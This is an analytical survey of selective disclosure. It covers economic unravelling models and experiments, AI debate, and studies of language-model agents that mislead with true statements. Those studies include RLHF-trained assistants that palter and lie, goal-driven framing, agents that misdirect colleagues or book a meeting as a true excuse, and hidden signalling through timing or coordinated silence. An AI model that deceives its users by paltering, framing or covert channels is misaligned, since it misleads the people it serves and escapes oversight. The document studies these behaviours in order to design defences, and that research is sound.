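Dye dropped the first assumption in 1985. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) explains that models of this kind assume a sender can't prove it has no information, so a sender with bad news can pretend to have none.

Suppose half the sellers have lost their certificates. Their cars still average 3. If the sellers who can prove a value of 1 or 2 also keep quiet, they make up a fifth of all sellers, and a silent car is worth:

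(0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5) / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 2.57

A car without a certificate on show sells for $2,570. The seller of a $3,000 car still shows its certificate, but the sellers of $1,000 and $2,000 cars gain $1,570 and $570 by hiding theirs. Buyers break even on average. The loss falls on sellers who have no certificate, because their cars are worth $3,000 on average.

Hiding declines only gradually as more sellers have certificates. The seller of a car worth 2 stays silent until fewer than one seller in six lacks a certificate, and the seller of the worst car gains from silence as long as anyone lacks one. Agents will often have an innocent reason for leaving a field blank, such as a records service that is offline or an owner who hasn't given permission, and an agent with something to hide can pass for one of them.

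One reply is to make the accident field mandatory. A buyer's agent might not notice that a listing has no accident field, but it would see "Accidents: not stated". It still couldn't tell whether the seller had lost the papers or was hiding them. The marketplace could ban blanks altogether, but that would shut out every seller without a certificate. Adding another provable value seems better. If an insurer can sign a statement that no record exists, sellers without certificates can prove that they have none and receive 3. Unraveling then reduces what the remaining silent sellers receive to 1, as before.

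The other reply is that the receiver should assume the worst. If a buyer's agent pays only 1 for any car offered without a certificate, the seller of a certified car worth 2 has to show the certificate to get more. But the agent also offers 1 for cars that have no certificate, and four in five of those are worth more. If the owners of these undervalued cars know what they are worth, they will leave, and the market will lose 40% of its cars.

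Assuming the worst also requires knowing what the worst is. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, give an example in which there is no worst case to assume. An incumbent knows which of two challengers, one left-wing and one right-wing, would suit a voter. The voter gets 1 from electing the better challenger, 0 from electing the other, and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. The incumbent loses the election if it discloses anything, so it prefers silence whichever challenger is better. The voter could force disclosure by taking silence to mean that one particular challenger is at least 90% likely to be the better one. But the incumbent has the same reason to stay silent in either case, so nothing justifies that inference. Gieczewski and Titova propose a test that rules it out, and a voter whose beliefs pass the test hears nothing, stays at fifty-fifty and re-elects the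 incumbent. A buyer's agent that doesn't know what a supplier is hoping for is in the same position.

The cost of proof can also stop the unravelling. In the five-car market, a certificate that costs the seller less than $500 doesn't change the outcome. At $600 there are two stable outcomes. If buyers pay $1,000 for a car without a certificate, the seller of the $2,000 car nets $1,400 by proving its value, so only the seller of the worst car stays silent. If buyers pay $1,500, the seller of the $2,000 car does better by staying silent too, and $1,500 is the correct price because it is the average value of the two uncertified cars. Bertomeu and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, an outcome with withholding exists even where full disclosure is also possible. A software agent can forward a signed record for almost nothing, but someone still has to pay for the inspection behind it,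 such as a workshop's test of the gearbox.

### True statements with a convenient cut-off

A provable claim can still be very broad. In Titova and Zhang's *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025), a message is any set of possibilities that includes the truth. For example, "worth at least $2,000" is a permitted message for both a $9,000 car and a $2,500 one.

This matters when the receiver has only a few actions to choose from. Suppose cars are worth anything from $0 to $10,000, with every value equally likely, and the marketplace fixes the price at $6,000. The buyer's agent can only buy or decline. If sellers had to prove exact values, it would buy the 40% of cars worth $6,000 or more. But if sellers can choose how much to prove, every seller whose car is worth at least $2,000 can prove only that. Those cars average exactly $6,000, so the buyer's agent may as well buy.

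| What sellers prove | Share of cars sold | Average value of a sold car | Buyer's average gain per car offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact value | 40% | $8,000 | $800 |
| "At least $2,000" | 80% | $6,000 | $0 |

The sellers have doubled their sales and taken the buyer's whole gain without saying anything false. The buyer is right about the average value, but half the cars it buys are worth less than it pays. The argument from 1981 doesn't help here because a $9,000 car sells for $6,000 whether or not its owner distinguishes it from the others, so the owner has no reason to do so.

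Titova and Zhang prove that an outcome like this, with one definite action for each possible truth, can occur in equilibrium whenever it meets two conditions. The sender must do at least as well, whatever the truth is, as it would by revealing everything, and the receiver's action must be its best choice given what it has learned. When the receiver has two actions and the truth can lie anywhere on a continuous scale, the sender can do as well as if it could commit in advance to any disclosure policy.

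Requiring proof constrains the sender more when there are fewer possible truths. In Titova and Zhang's courtroom example, a defendant is guilty with probability 30%, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who could commit in advance to a partly random policy would win convictions in 60% of cases. A prosecutor limited to verifiable messages wins only the 30% in which the defendant is guilty, because the defendant is either guilty or innocent and there are no middling cases to group with the strong ones.

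A schema can fix the cut-off so that the sender can't choose it. If the value field offers only "below $6,000" and "$6,000 or more", no seller can claim "at least $2,000". Cars with a blank field then average no more than $5,000, the buyer's agent declines them, and sales fall back to 40%. Cryptographic proofs that a car's mileage is below some figure also reveal much less if the seller picks the figure. Choosing the cut-off is hard for the designer because the right one depends on the buyer's decision, and buyers differ.

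### People are too trusting of silence

The remaining assumption is that receivers draw the right conclusion from silence, and in the laboratory many don't. In the simple disclosure game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. On average they predicted receivers' responses accurately, so they had good reason to expect withholding to benefit them. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen. A buyer's agent that starts every negotiation with an empty memory gets no such feedback unless its owner supplies it.

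Listings usually have several fields, and *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment on that case. Senders disclosed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes instead of one, because they expected that showing one and leaving out the other would look suspicious. Receivers did not become more suspicious, so they missed the connection between the filled-in field and the blank one. The extra honesty therefore depended on the senders' mistaken belief, which an agent that learns from its results would probably lose.

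### Picking the best evidence from a large pile

A seller may have far more evidence than it can show. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested this situation with 414 students at two New York universities. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. The balls in the red urn were 45% A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D, and the yellow urn had these percentages in reverse order, so an A was evidence for red. The sender saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver some of those balls, but no others. The receiver then stated the probability that the urn was red, and earned more on average for a more accurate answer. The sender earned more the higher the stated probability, whatever the urn's colour.

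The six versions of the game differed only in how many balls the computer drew and how many the sender could show. Both players knew these numbers. Everyone played 30 rounds, and Farina and colleagues analysed the last 15. They measured how informative the communication was by the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess. A correlation of 1 would mean that receivers always learned the colour. The table also shows what the correlation would have been if receivers had used the messages as well as possible.

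| Balls drawn | Most the sender could show | Share of that limit shown | Correlation predicted by theory | Correlation with ideal receivers | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 1 | 100% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 3 | 95% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 3 | 97% | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

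When senders could show all their balls, they hid about a third of them. When they had more balls than they could show, they left almost no blanks, because they could nearly always fill the message with good balls. A rule against blanks would therefore have had almost no effect in the four versions where senders could choose which balls to show.

An A is decent evidence of a red urn if the computer drew only one ball. If it drew 50, nearly every sender has an A to show, even with a yellow urn. If all of them showed it, the probability of red after seeing an A would be barely above 50%. Receivers' average guess after seeing an A fell from 82% to 64%, but with 50 balls drawn and one shown, their guesses were still about 10 percentage points too high, given how senders actually behaved. Receivers' errors were about as large when the sender showed nothing, at 10 and 15 points in the two versions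 where this was common. When receivers saw everything the sender had drawn, they guessed 5 points too high in one version and 3 too low in the other.

The messages carried more information than theory predicts for 50 balls because, when the urn was yellow, some senders avoided showing the As that would have misled the receiver. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception-averse. When senders could show three balls out of 50, the deception-averse made up 17% of senders and earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who always showed their best evidence. Training an agent on its earnings would tend to remove this restraint.

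Deception-averse senders also weaken the case for mandatory disclosure. With one ball drawn, such a sender who drew an A from the yellow urn could stay silent, which was itself informative. Farina and colleagues simulated a rule that forces senders to show the ball. The correlation stayed at 0.32 if receivers reacted as before and rose to 0.34 if their average responses became correct.

Asking for more evidence helped when the sender had little to choose from. With ten balls drawn, raising the limit from one to three lifted the actual correlation from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50 drawn, it made no significant difference. An agent may have a lot of evidence to choose from, and the receiver may not know how much. A seller's agent can request the same gearbox test from many workshops and attach the best certificate, and unlike the students, the buyer doesn't know how many tests there were. A mandatory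 field is more useful if it asks for specific evidence, such as the result of the one test that the marketplace booked, than if it asks for "a test result". Farina and colleagues discuss such rules but warn that they can backfire, because a sender with more evidence to choose from can sometimes make a stronger case for something true.

Selection can also build up as evidence passes from one agent to the next. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) models a chain of agents in which each receives whatever its predecessor chose to pass on, adds one observation, and decides what to pass to its successor. An agent can hide observations but can't invent them, and it gains if its successor is optimistic. One of the paper's applications is to managers who tell new workers stories about how well effort is rewarded. The model would also fit a chain of software agents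 passing on test results, if each gained from the next one's optimism.

Antić and Pei find that agents become more selective as messages get through more reliably, until they pass on only the most favourable kind of observation. Each extra piece of good news implies another stretch of time in which the agents saw bad news and withheld it. When messages rarely get lost, those stretches are long, so only very good news is worth passing on. An engineer who stops messages between agents from getting lost might therefore make their reports more one-sided. In Dye's model, by contrast, a sender that is more likely to have evidence hides less of it.

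### How language models respond to proof

A rule that allows only provable claims helps little if the receiver gives unproved claims the same weight. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tests how ten language models respond to each kind of claim. An inventor's agent and an investor's agent negotiate in an "NDAI zone", a sealed area of a computer chip. If they reach no deal, the program deletes everything they said. The inventor's agent can then safely describe the whole invention, which it would otherwise keep back in case the investor took the idea without paying.

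The inventor's agent can tell whether it is running in such a zone only from the text it receives. Bottazzi and Park gave it either a plain statement about its environment or a statement plus the result of an attestation, which is a proof from the chip of which program is running. The attestation was simulated by a tool that returned "true" or "false". Each model answered an investor's question about ten inventions, five times per condition, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored each answer from 0 (reveals nothing) to 1 (reveals everything).

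| What the inventor's agent was given | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| A statement that it is not in a protected zone | 0.303 |
| A statement that it is in one | 0.445 |
| The same statement and an attestation that passes | 0.468 |
| The same statement and an attestation that fails | 0.091 |

On average, the unproved statement raised disclosure by 0.142, and a passing attestation added only 0.023. The effect of a passing attestation varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.569 to 0.163 and GPT-4o fell by a similar proportion. GPT-5.2 barely changed. A failed attestation made all ten models disclose less than they had with the unproved statement alone.

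These scores measure only indirectly how the models interpreted the proof. A model might reveal less after a successful check because the mention of security made it more careful in general, and Bottazzi and Park acknowledge that the link between disclosure and confidence is an assumption. The study also has no condition in which the other side could have given proof but chose not to, which would be needed to test unravelling. In the condition with only a statement, the agent had no way to check it, so the missing proof was not suspicious in itself.

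Still, it seems unwise to let the model judge whether a claim is proven, because a forged "true" and a real one look the same in its input. Ordinary software can check signatures before the message reaches the model and delete any claim that fails, so the model never has to choose between proven and unproven claims.

### Debate with true pixels

If a sender picks misleading evidence, an opponent with access to the same evidence can show what the sender left out. This is part of the idea behind AI debate, a proposal for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner.

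Irving, Christiano and Amodei tried a version without words in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two debaters see a picture of a handwritten digit. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a program trained to recognise digits from a handful of pixels. They can choose which pixels to reveal but can't alter them.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Judge's accuracy after a debate |
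|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

A single debater choosing all six pixels would be like a sender in Farina's experiment, but choosing from 784 pixels instead of a set of balls. An opponent can counter a misleading choice by revealing other pixels. For example, a pixel that makes a 7 look like a 1 is less convincing once the judge has seen pixels from the bar across the top. But with six pixels, the judge still got one picture in nine wrong, even though every pixel it saw was accurate.

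### When true facts mislead the judge

Kovařík and Carey studied why this can happen in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019). In their "feature debate", the world consists of a list of features, and the question has a numerical answer that depends on them. Each debater proposes an answer, and they take turns revealing true features. The judge works out the expected answer from the features it has seen, without considering why the debaters picked them. The debater whose proposal is closer to the judge's answer wins.

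Suppose a car has passed eight of ten safety checks, and a judge must decide how many it passed. The judge initially thinks each check is equally likely to be a pass or a failure. One debater answers 8 and the other 5, and each may reveal two checks. The honest debater reveals two passes, and its opponent reveals the two failures. The judge counts two passes and expects three more among the six unseen checks, so the wrong answer, 5, wins even though all four revealed results are true. The same answer would win for any number of passes from two to eight, though it is right only if the car passed five.

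A longer debate fixes the problem in this example, because after ten checks the judge has seen everything. In general, feature debate finds the truth when the debaters have time to reveal every feature that matters, and it can fail badly when they don't. If the answer depends on whether the number of failed checks is odd or even, and each check independently has a 50% chance of failing, a judge who has seen nine of the ten results can still only guess. Identifying digits is easier, since a few well-chosen pixels are usually enough.

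A judge could be more suspicious and ask what each debater has left out. In the car example, it would notice that almost any car has two passes and two failures to show, and would conclude only that the answer lies between 2 and 8, which is correct but not useful. Letting the debaters accuse each other of withholding evidence may not help either. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a court in which two opposed parties gather evidence and choose what to disclose. A cross-examiner then tries to persuade the court that the opponent withheld something relevant. They find that cross-examination makes the court's decisions worse without suitable safeguards.

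### Debates with verified quotations

Language models have to debate in ordinary language, but software can still verify part of what they say. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), models argued about the answer to a question on a story that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked each quotation that matched the text exactly. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it. Weaker language models acting as judges did so 76% of the time with debate and 48% without it.

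*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) compared debate with a single adviser, using human debaters and the same kind of stories. The single adviser argued for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one otherwise. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with a single adviser, so having an opponent helped even though the single adviser could also quote the text.

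Neither experiment separates the effect of checking quotations from the effect of the debaters' other writing, which was free text. The tool confirms that the quoted words appear in the story, so it would approve a lying character's line. Only an opponent who has read the story can point out the lie, and a buyer's agent dealing with one seller has no such opponent to rely on.

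## Can language models mislead with true statements alone?

A debater can mislead the judge while quoting a story accurately, and a seller's agent can mislead a buyer with claims that would all pass a fact-check. One way is implicature, suggesting something false without stating it. If language models do this readily, a marketplace that rejects every false claim still doesn't protect its buyers from being misled.

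### Why checking each sentence isn't enough

Suppose the buyer's agent asks whether the car has ever been in an accident, and the seller's agent answers, "The last owner scraped the bumper while parking." The answer is true, but an earlier owner had a major crash in the car, and the buyer's agent will probably conclude that the scrape was the car's worst accident.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners reach such conclusions. They assume that the speaker is cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, a cooperative speaker gives as much information as the conversation requires and no more, tries to say what is true, stays relevant and is clear. The buyer's agent can then reason in three steps:

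1. It asked about accidents, so the answer should cover the accidents that matter.
2. A cooperative seller who knew of a crash would have mentioned it before a scrape.
3. The seller's agent mentioned only a scrape, so there was no crash.

The answer gives too little information, but it isn't false, and a fact-checker tests only for falsehood. The fact-checker would confirm the bumper repair and pass the message. The buyer's agent inferred the false statement, "there was no crash", from a message that doesn't contain it.

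A better checker would have to check statements against the conversation as well as the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* explains that this kind of implicature depends on context. If the buyer's agent had asked why the bumper was a slightly different colour, the same answer would have suggested nothing about other accidents. A speaker can also cancel an implicature. The seller's agent could add "and an earlier owner crashed it" without contradicting itself, which it couldn't do if it had written "the car has never crashed". So if the buyer complains later, the seller can truthfully reply that its agent never denied a crash.

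Tools that look for lies inside a model can also miss true statements that mislead. *Telling FIBS* (2026) aims to detect statements that a model believes to be false, and explicitly excludes misleading but true ones. Shi and colleagues suggest that a strategically deceptive system may prefer true statements because they are the hardest to detect and penalize.

An alternative is to measure what the listener ends up believing. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses a measure called belief misalignment, which matched people's judgments of deception more closely than four earlier measures did. Researchers can use it in a simulation, where they know the truth, but a marketplace operator usually can't verify the facts about the car or see what the buyer's agent has inferred.

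### Accurate arguments for false conclusions

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of a truth rule. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a language model instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three studies as false and 2% as true, so a model that argued for a theory was almost always defending a false conclusion.

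The first three studies used versions of GPT-4o:

| Model and rule | People | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, could invent evidence | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard model, could invent evidence | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard model, accurate arguments only | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

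The accuracy rule, which is only a few lines in a prompt, cut the model's ability to spread a false belief by more than half. The model's ability to correct a false belief fell slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance.

Belief still rose by 4.6 points, but true statements may not account for all of that, because 5.9% of the claims were false. Conversations had about 12 checkable claims each, so roughly two false claims appeared in every three conversations. Costello and colleagues looked separately at the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy. Belief rose by 5.1 points in those that followed the accuracy rule, and by 11.5 points in those where the standard model could invent evidence. They conclude that the effect doesn't depend on widespread falsehood, and that the model appears to palter, which means implying something false by stressing suggestive facts,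 dropping context or putting true claims side by side.

The researchers' conclusion seems right, but their comparison doesn't completely isolate true statements. A conversation with high average accuracy can still contain one false claim that produces much of the effect. They also made the comparison after the fact. Most of the remaining effect probably comes from accurate claims, though nobody has measured how much.

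The average rise of 4.6 points also combines two very different kinds of conversation. In 14.8% of the conversations where the model was told to argue for the theory accurately, it didn't do so. It often began laying out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Belief must therefore have risen by nearly 8 points in the other conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as when it was free to invent evidence.

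This may make the rule look stronger than it would be in a market. A model looking for accurate evidence that the moon landing was a hoax will find a great deal of evidence that it was real. But a seller's agent can easily find accurate things to write in a car's favor, since even a bad car has some good features.

The numbers also warrant caution. The researchers recruited each group separately, and participants averaged 48 years old in the accuracy-rule study and 59 in the comparison study. The researchers did not preregister an analysis plan for the accuracy-rule study, and they label its results exploratory.

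In the fourth study, 1,272 people talked with newer models that had permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when its instructions were to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three mostly complied:

| Model | False claims when it argued for the theory | Rise in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | 20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | 16.1 |

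Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the one that made the fewest false claims moved people the most. A count of false claims is therefore a poor guide to how much a model misleads.

### The same six facts, arranged differently

Costello's models were instructed to argue for a conclusion. Companies more often give an agent an ordinary business goal and let it choose the method. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested whether such a goal is enough to distort how a model presents facts.

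The 160 scenarios cover eight areas, including finance, healthcare and law. Each describes a person with a decision to make and gives six facts, three that favour an institution's goal and three that count against it. A model summarises the facts twice. In the neutral version, its task is only to support the decision. In the other, it has a role at the institution, such as enrolment specialist for a health plan that wants more families to sign up. Nobody instructs the model to mislead or rewards it for success.

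Five measures compare the two summaries. The table gives the average change across 12 model configurations, which include some models both with and without extended reasoning. A positive number means a shift in favour of the goal or, for specificity, a loss of detail.

| Measure | How it is calculated for each summary | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Share of favourable facts included, minus share of adverse facts included | 0.006 |
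| Emphasis | Text about favourable facts minus text about adverse facts, divided by the total of both | 0.056 |
| Ordering | Share of favourable–adverse pairs in which the favourable fact comes first | 0.106 |
| Specificity | Share of the numbers in the facts that the summary leaves out | 0.016 |
| Framing | Average score of the wording: 1 if it favours the goal, 0 if neutral, −1 if it works against it | 0.202 |

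Three favourable and three adverse facts form nine pairs, so the ordering result means that about one favourable fact per summary moved ahead of an adverse one. The framing result is equivalent to one mention in five changing from neutral wording to wording that favoured the goal. Framing shifted significantly in all 12 configurations, ordering in 11 and emphasis in seven.

Giving the models a goal hardly changed which facts they included. With a goal, they still included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the adverse ones. But the share of summaries that left out at least one fact more than doubled, from 3.2% to 7.1%.

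In one scenario, a health plan can cost a family up to $8,900 a year out of pocket and covers care outside its network only in listed emergencies. A neutral summary and one written to encourage enrolment both mentioned all six facts in the scenario. The neutral summary warned that these terms made costs unpredictable, while the other put the maximum at "just $8,900" and presented the emergency cover as a safety net.

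The second summary also stated that the restriction kept premiums low, which none of the facts supported. The neutral prompt included an instruction to use only the facts provided, and the prompt with the goal didn't, so part of the difference might come from that instruction. When Giannouris and colleagues deleted it from the neutral prompt for two small models, the change in ordering shrank by a quarter to a third, while framing stayed almost the same.

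To test whether these shifts mislead anyone, two readers compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was goal-driven. They said the goal-driven summary gave a better impression than the evidence warranted in 56% of judgments on the 25 most distorted pairs, and in 14% of judgments on the 25 least distorted. The scores track something that readers notice, but even the most distorted summaries often seemed fair to them.

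The researchers tested two small models with a short instruction to keep every fact and not to soften or amplify any of them. The instruction reduced the framing shift from 0.18 to 0.07 in one model and from 0.23 to 0.09 in the other.

### What would a schema with fixed order and wording remove?

JANUS has no condition in which models fill in a form, so the effect of using one has to be inferred from its results. A schema that fixes the order of the fields stops the sender from choosing what comes first. If it also fixes the permitted values, the sender can't write "just $8,900" or elaborate on one field more than another. Together, these restrictions would prevent the changes in ordering, framing and emphasis. The change in selection would still be possible, but it was tiny. On these figures, typed fields look like a strong remedy for misleading presentation.

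However, the small change in selection may grow if models can't soften facts. The models in JANUS could soften a fact instead of hiding it. A seller's agent that can't soften "major accident" may be more likely to send "not stated", and the buyer's agent would then have to interpret silence again. Running the same scenarios with a form in place of a summary could test this.

JANUS also gave each model a balanced set of relevant facts. In a market, though, the schema's designer has to decide in advance which facts get a field. If the designer didn't think of flood damage, a seller's agent can fill in every field honestly without telling the buyer about it.

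Even a fixed value can imply more than it states. Suppose the seller's agent enters "minor" in the accident field for the car with the scraped bumper and the earlier crash. The car has had a minor accident, but the buyer's agent infers that it hasn't had a major one. The designer can prevent this by defining the field as the most serious accident on record. "Minor" would then be false, and an insurer with the record wouldn't sign it.

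With this kind of definition, a third party can check what the receiver would otherwise have to infer, which ordinary prose rarely allows. But it works only for inferences the designer foresaw. For example, the schema would reveal a crash since the last inspection only if it required the dates of both the crash and the inspection.

### Training for approval

A model can also learn to mislead without being given a goal in its prompt. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants that had information on the features of several products, while the user could see only the prices. They compared two small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. The training rewarded immediate user satisfaction, which gave the models an incentive to mislead even though it didn't instruct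 them to, because a user who wants a feature is happier to hear that the cheapest product has it.

Paltering became 57.8% more frequent after training, and it also became more harmful. The researchers estimated how much each misleading tactic lowered the value that users got from their choices. The estimate for paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89, while the estimate for claims without evidence stayed at about 0.55.

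Outright falsehoods increased as well. When the assistant knew that a product lacked the feature the user wanted, it claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% after. The reward penalized neither falsehoods nor half-truths, and both increased. Half-truths might have persisted even if the training had penalized each false claim, but Liang and colleagues didn't test that.

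The figures for paltering are less certain than those for false claims because another language model assigned the labels, and people given the same task agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. The trained models are also old and small. In a separate test without training, the researchers gave larger models a conflict of interest between the user and an institution, and every form of misleading language they measured, including paltering, became more common.

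### Vague answers in a game of hidden roles

Games with secret roles give some players a reason to deceive, even if nobody tells them to lie. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had agents running Llama 3.2 play 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us*. A few secret killers (impostors) hide among the other players (crewmates). Players discuss and vote on whom to eject, so an impostor has to avoid suspicion to survive.

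A classifier labelled 91.2% of the deceptive utterances as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal answers, such as a speaker saying they were near the storage room but didn't really see what happened. It labelled only 2.2% as false statements and 0.7% as withholding a relevant fact. The rest didn't fit a category.

The agents rarely asserted anything, so this is not good evidence of a strong preference for misleading without lying. About 98% of what they wrote in meetings was a suggestion or request, such as proposing that everyone check a certain room, and a suggestion can't be false. Equivocation was also the most common label among crewmates, who had no murders to hide, so some of it may be how a weak model talks under pressure. No type of deception, including equivocation, predicted who won.

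Vagueness is the easiest of these tactics for a schema to block. If the schema had a field for the player's last location, an impostor would have to enter the true room, a false one or "not stated".

### A true reason in place of the real one

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) put agents in a situation where honesty was awkward, but neither told them to deceive nor rewarded them for it. Personal agents on a simulated company's messaging system have to assign four employees to two tasks. Alice and Carol, the two data scientists, must each take a different task, and one of the tasks involves working with Bob. Private messages reveal that both women avoid Bob because he has harassed them. Each has simply asked her agent to handle the assignment. The agents have been told not to reveal private information, but the agent chairing the discussion keeps asking what the actual obstacle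 is.

An agent that wants to keep its employee away from Bob can reveal the secret, refuse to explain, give way, or offer a misleading reason. Of 140 agents running seven open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid Bob. They divided as follows:

| What the agent did | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misdirected without making a false claim | 66 | 49% |
| Made at least one false claim | 41 | 30% |
| Neither | 28 | 21% |

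Agents misdirected by presenting a true consideration as if it were the deciding one, for example that the other task would give Alice a chance to learn. Only eight of the 41 false claims were outright inventions. Most started from real past work but drew a conclusion that the agent's own information contradicted.

These rates come from a single scenario, in which many people would find a polite excuse better than exposing Alice's secret in a channel that Bob reads. Still, they show that agents will mislead colleagues without being told to, and that they do so more often with true statements than with false ones. In the grocery negotiations, informed agents also misled or withheld information more often than they lied.

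Agents were more misleading when they were restricted in what they could reveal. Without a confidentiality instruction, 71% of agents disclosed that Bob was the reason, and 38% avoided deception altogether. With a strong confidentiality instruction, only 1% disclosed it, and 21% avoided deception altogether. A designer who forbids a topic should therefore consider what agents will write when someone asks about it.

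An instruction never to lie made little difference. Taraz and colleagues compared 100 agents with this rule and 100 without it. The number that made false claims differed by two between the groups, and the number that misdirected differed by four. The agents' written reasoning suggests why. Of the 20 agents that noted their claim was false before making it, 18 then argued themselves out of the doubt. A rule that lets the model decide what counts as a lie is weakest when the model has a reason to decide wrongly. GPT-4o obeyed its accuracy rule much better when it discussed conspiracy theories, where it had no secret to protect.

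A narrower vocabulary, such as a form with a field for the preferred task but none for the reason, might have helped more. Taraz and colleagues point out that agents could have kept the secret honestly if they had been free to state a preference without explaining it, which is why the chair had to press for reasons. The form would have removed that pressure, but it wouldn't have settled who works with Bob. Even with free text, only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed.

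In another version of the experiment, the agents could create a true excuse. A colleague named George asks whether Alice is free at 4 pm. Shortly afterwards, Bob proposes 4 pm for the first meeting about the task Alice wants to avoid. Her agent can accept George's request and then truthfully tell Bob that she is booked. GPT-5.6 Sol presented this booking as a fixed obstacle in eight of ten runs. In the main experiment, 11 of its 20 agents had made no deceptive statement, but their confidentiality instruction was less strict. When Alice had no reason to avoid Bob, her agent usually asked George to move his meeting.

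The booking backs up the agent's excuse, much as a postal agent backs up its claim to have a letter by writing a decoy afterwards. Anyone who checks Alice's calendar will find the 4 pm meeting, so a rule that permits only verifiable claims would allow the excuse. The deception shows when the same agent treats the same meeting as movable in conversations where it has nothing to hide, but a colleague who sees only one conversation can't make that comparison.

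## Can timing and actions carry messages that the vocabulary excludes?

Alice's agent misled Bob by booking a meeting, so a rule that covered only messages wouldn't have stopped it. Any choice that one agent is free to make and another can observe may give the observer information, even if neither agent intends this and they share no code.

Suppose a seller's agent answers questions about the gearbox within a second 80% of the time when the gearbox is good, but only 40% of the time when it is worn. A buyer's agent that considers the two conditions equally likely and gets a quick answer should raise its probability that the gearbox is good to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds, regardless of the answer's content. A choice reveals nothing only if the agent would make it equally often whatever it knew. Once sellers' agents learn how buyers interpret their delays, they can mislead buyers by answering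 just as quickly about worn gearboxes.

An agent can also inform a receiver through its choice among permitted messages, as Hanabi partners did when they gave true hints a second meaning. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that language-model agents can learn through repeated interaction to convey undisclosed information in ordinary task messages.

### Silence at an agreed time

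If two agents know when a message is due, its absence is informative too. Suppose an inspection service promises to write to the buyer's agent by noon if a car fails its test. If no message arrives by then, the buyer's agent can conclude that the car passed. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) credits the computer scientist Leslie Lamport with emphasising that agents can communicate through such "null messages". Null messages work only in synchronous systems, where messages arrive within a known time.

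Silence is less reliable if the sender can crash, because a crashed service doesn't write either. In *Silence* (2018), Goren and Moses worked out what reliable silence requires. Suppose at most f agents can crash. If f + 1 agents all know the test result and each would report a failure by noon, at least one of them must be working, so the buyer's agent can trust their joint silence. With up to two crashes, it takes three silent agents. Goren and Moses call such a group a silent choir and prove that conveying a fact in this setting requires either a silent choir or a chain of messages. *Fire!* (2021) notes that silent choirs also work if the faulty agents behave arbitrarily, but that messages may then be false.

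This theorem offers little protection against private codes because it is about certainty. Two sellers' agents that want to keep prices high can profit even from a signal that is right nine times out of ten.

Timing can also carry information. If the seller's agent can send its car form in any of 64 distinguishable seconds, the most it can convey with one form doubles from 6 bits to 12.

A platform could reduce signaling through timing by holding all messages and releasing them together once a minute. It could also require every agent to send something in every round, so that "nothing to report" is an ordinary value in the schema that a supervisor can see. Both measures slow down negotiations, and an agent that may choose which minute to reply in can still convey some information through that choice.

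### The date of a disclosure

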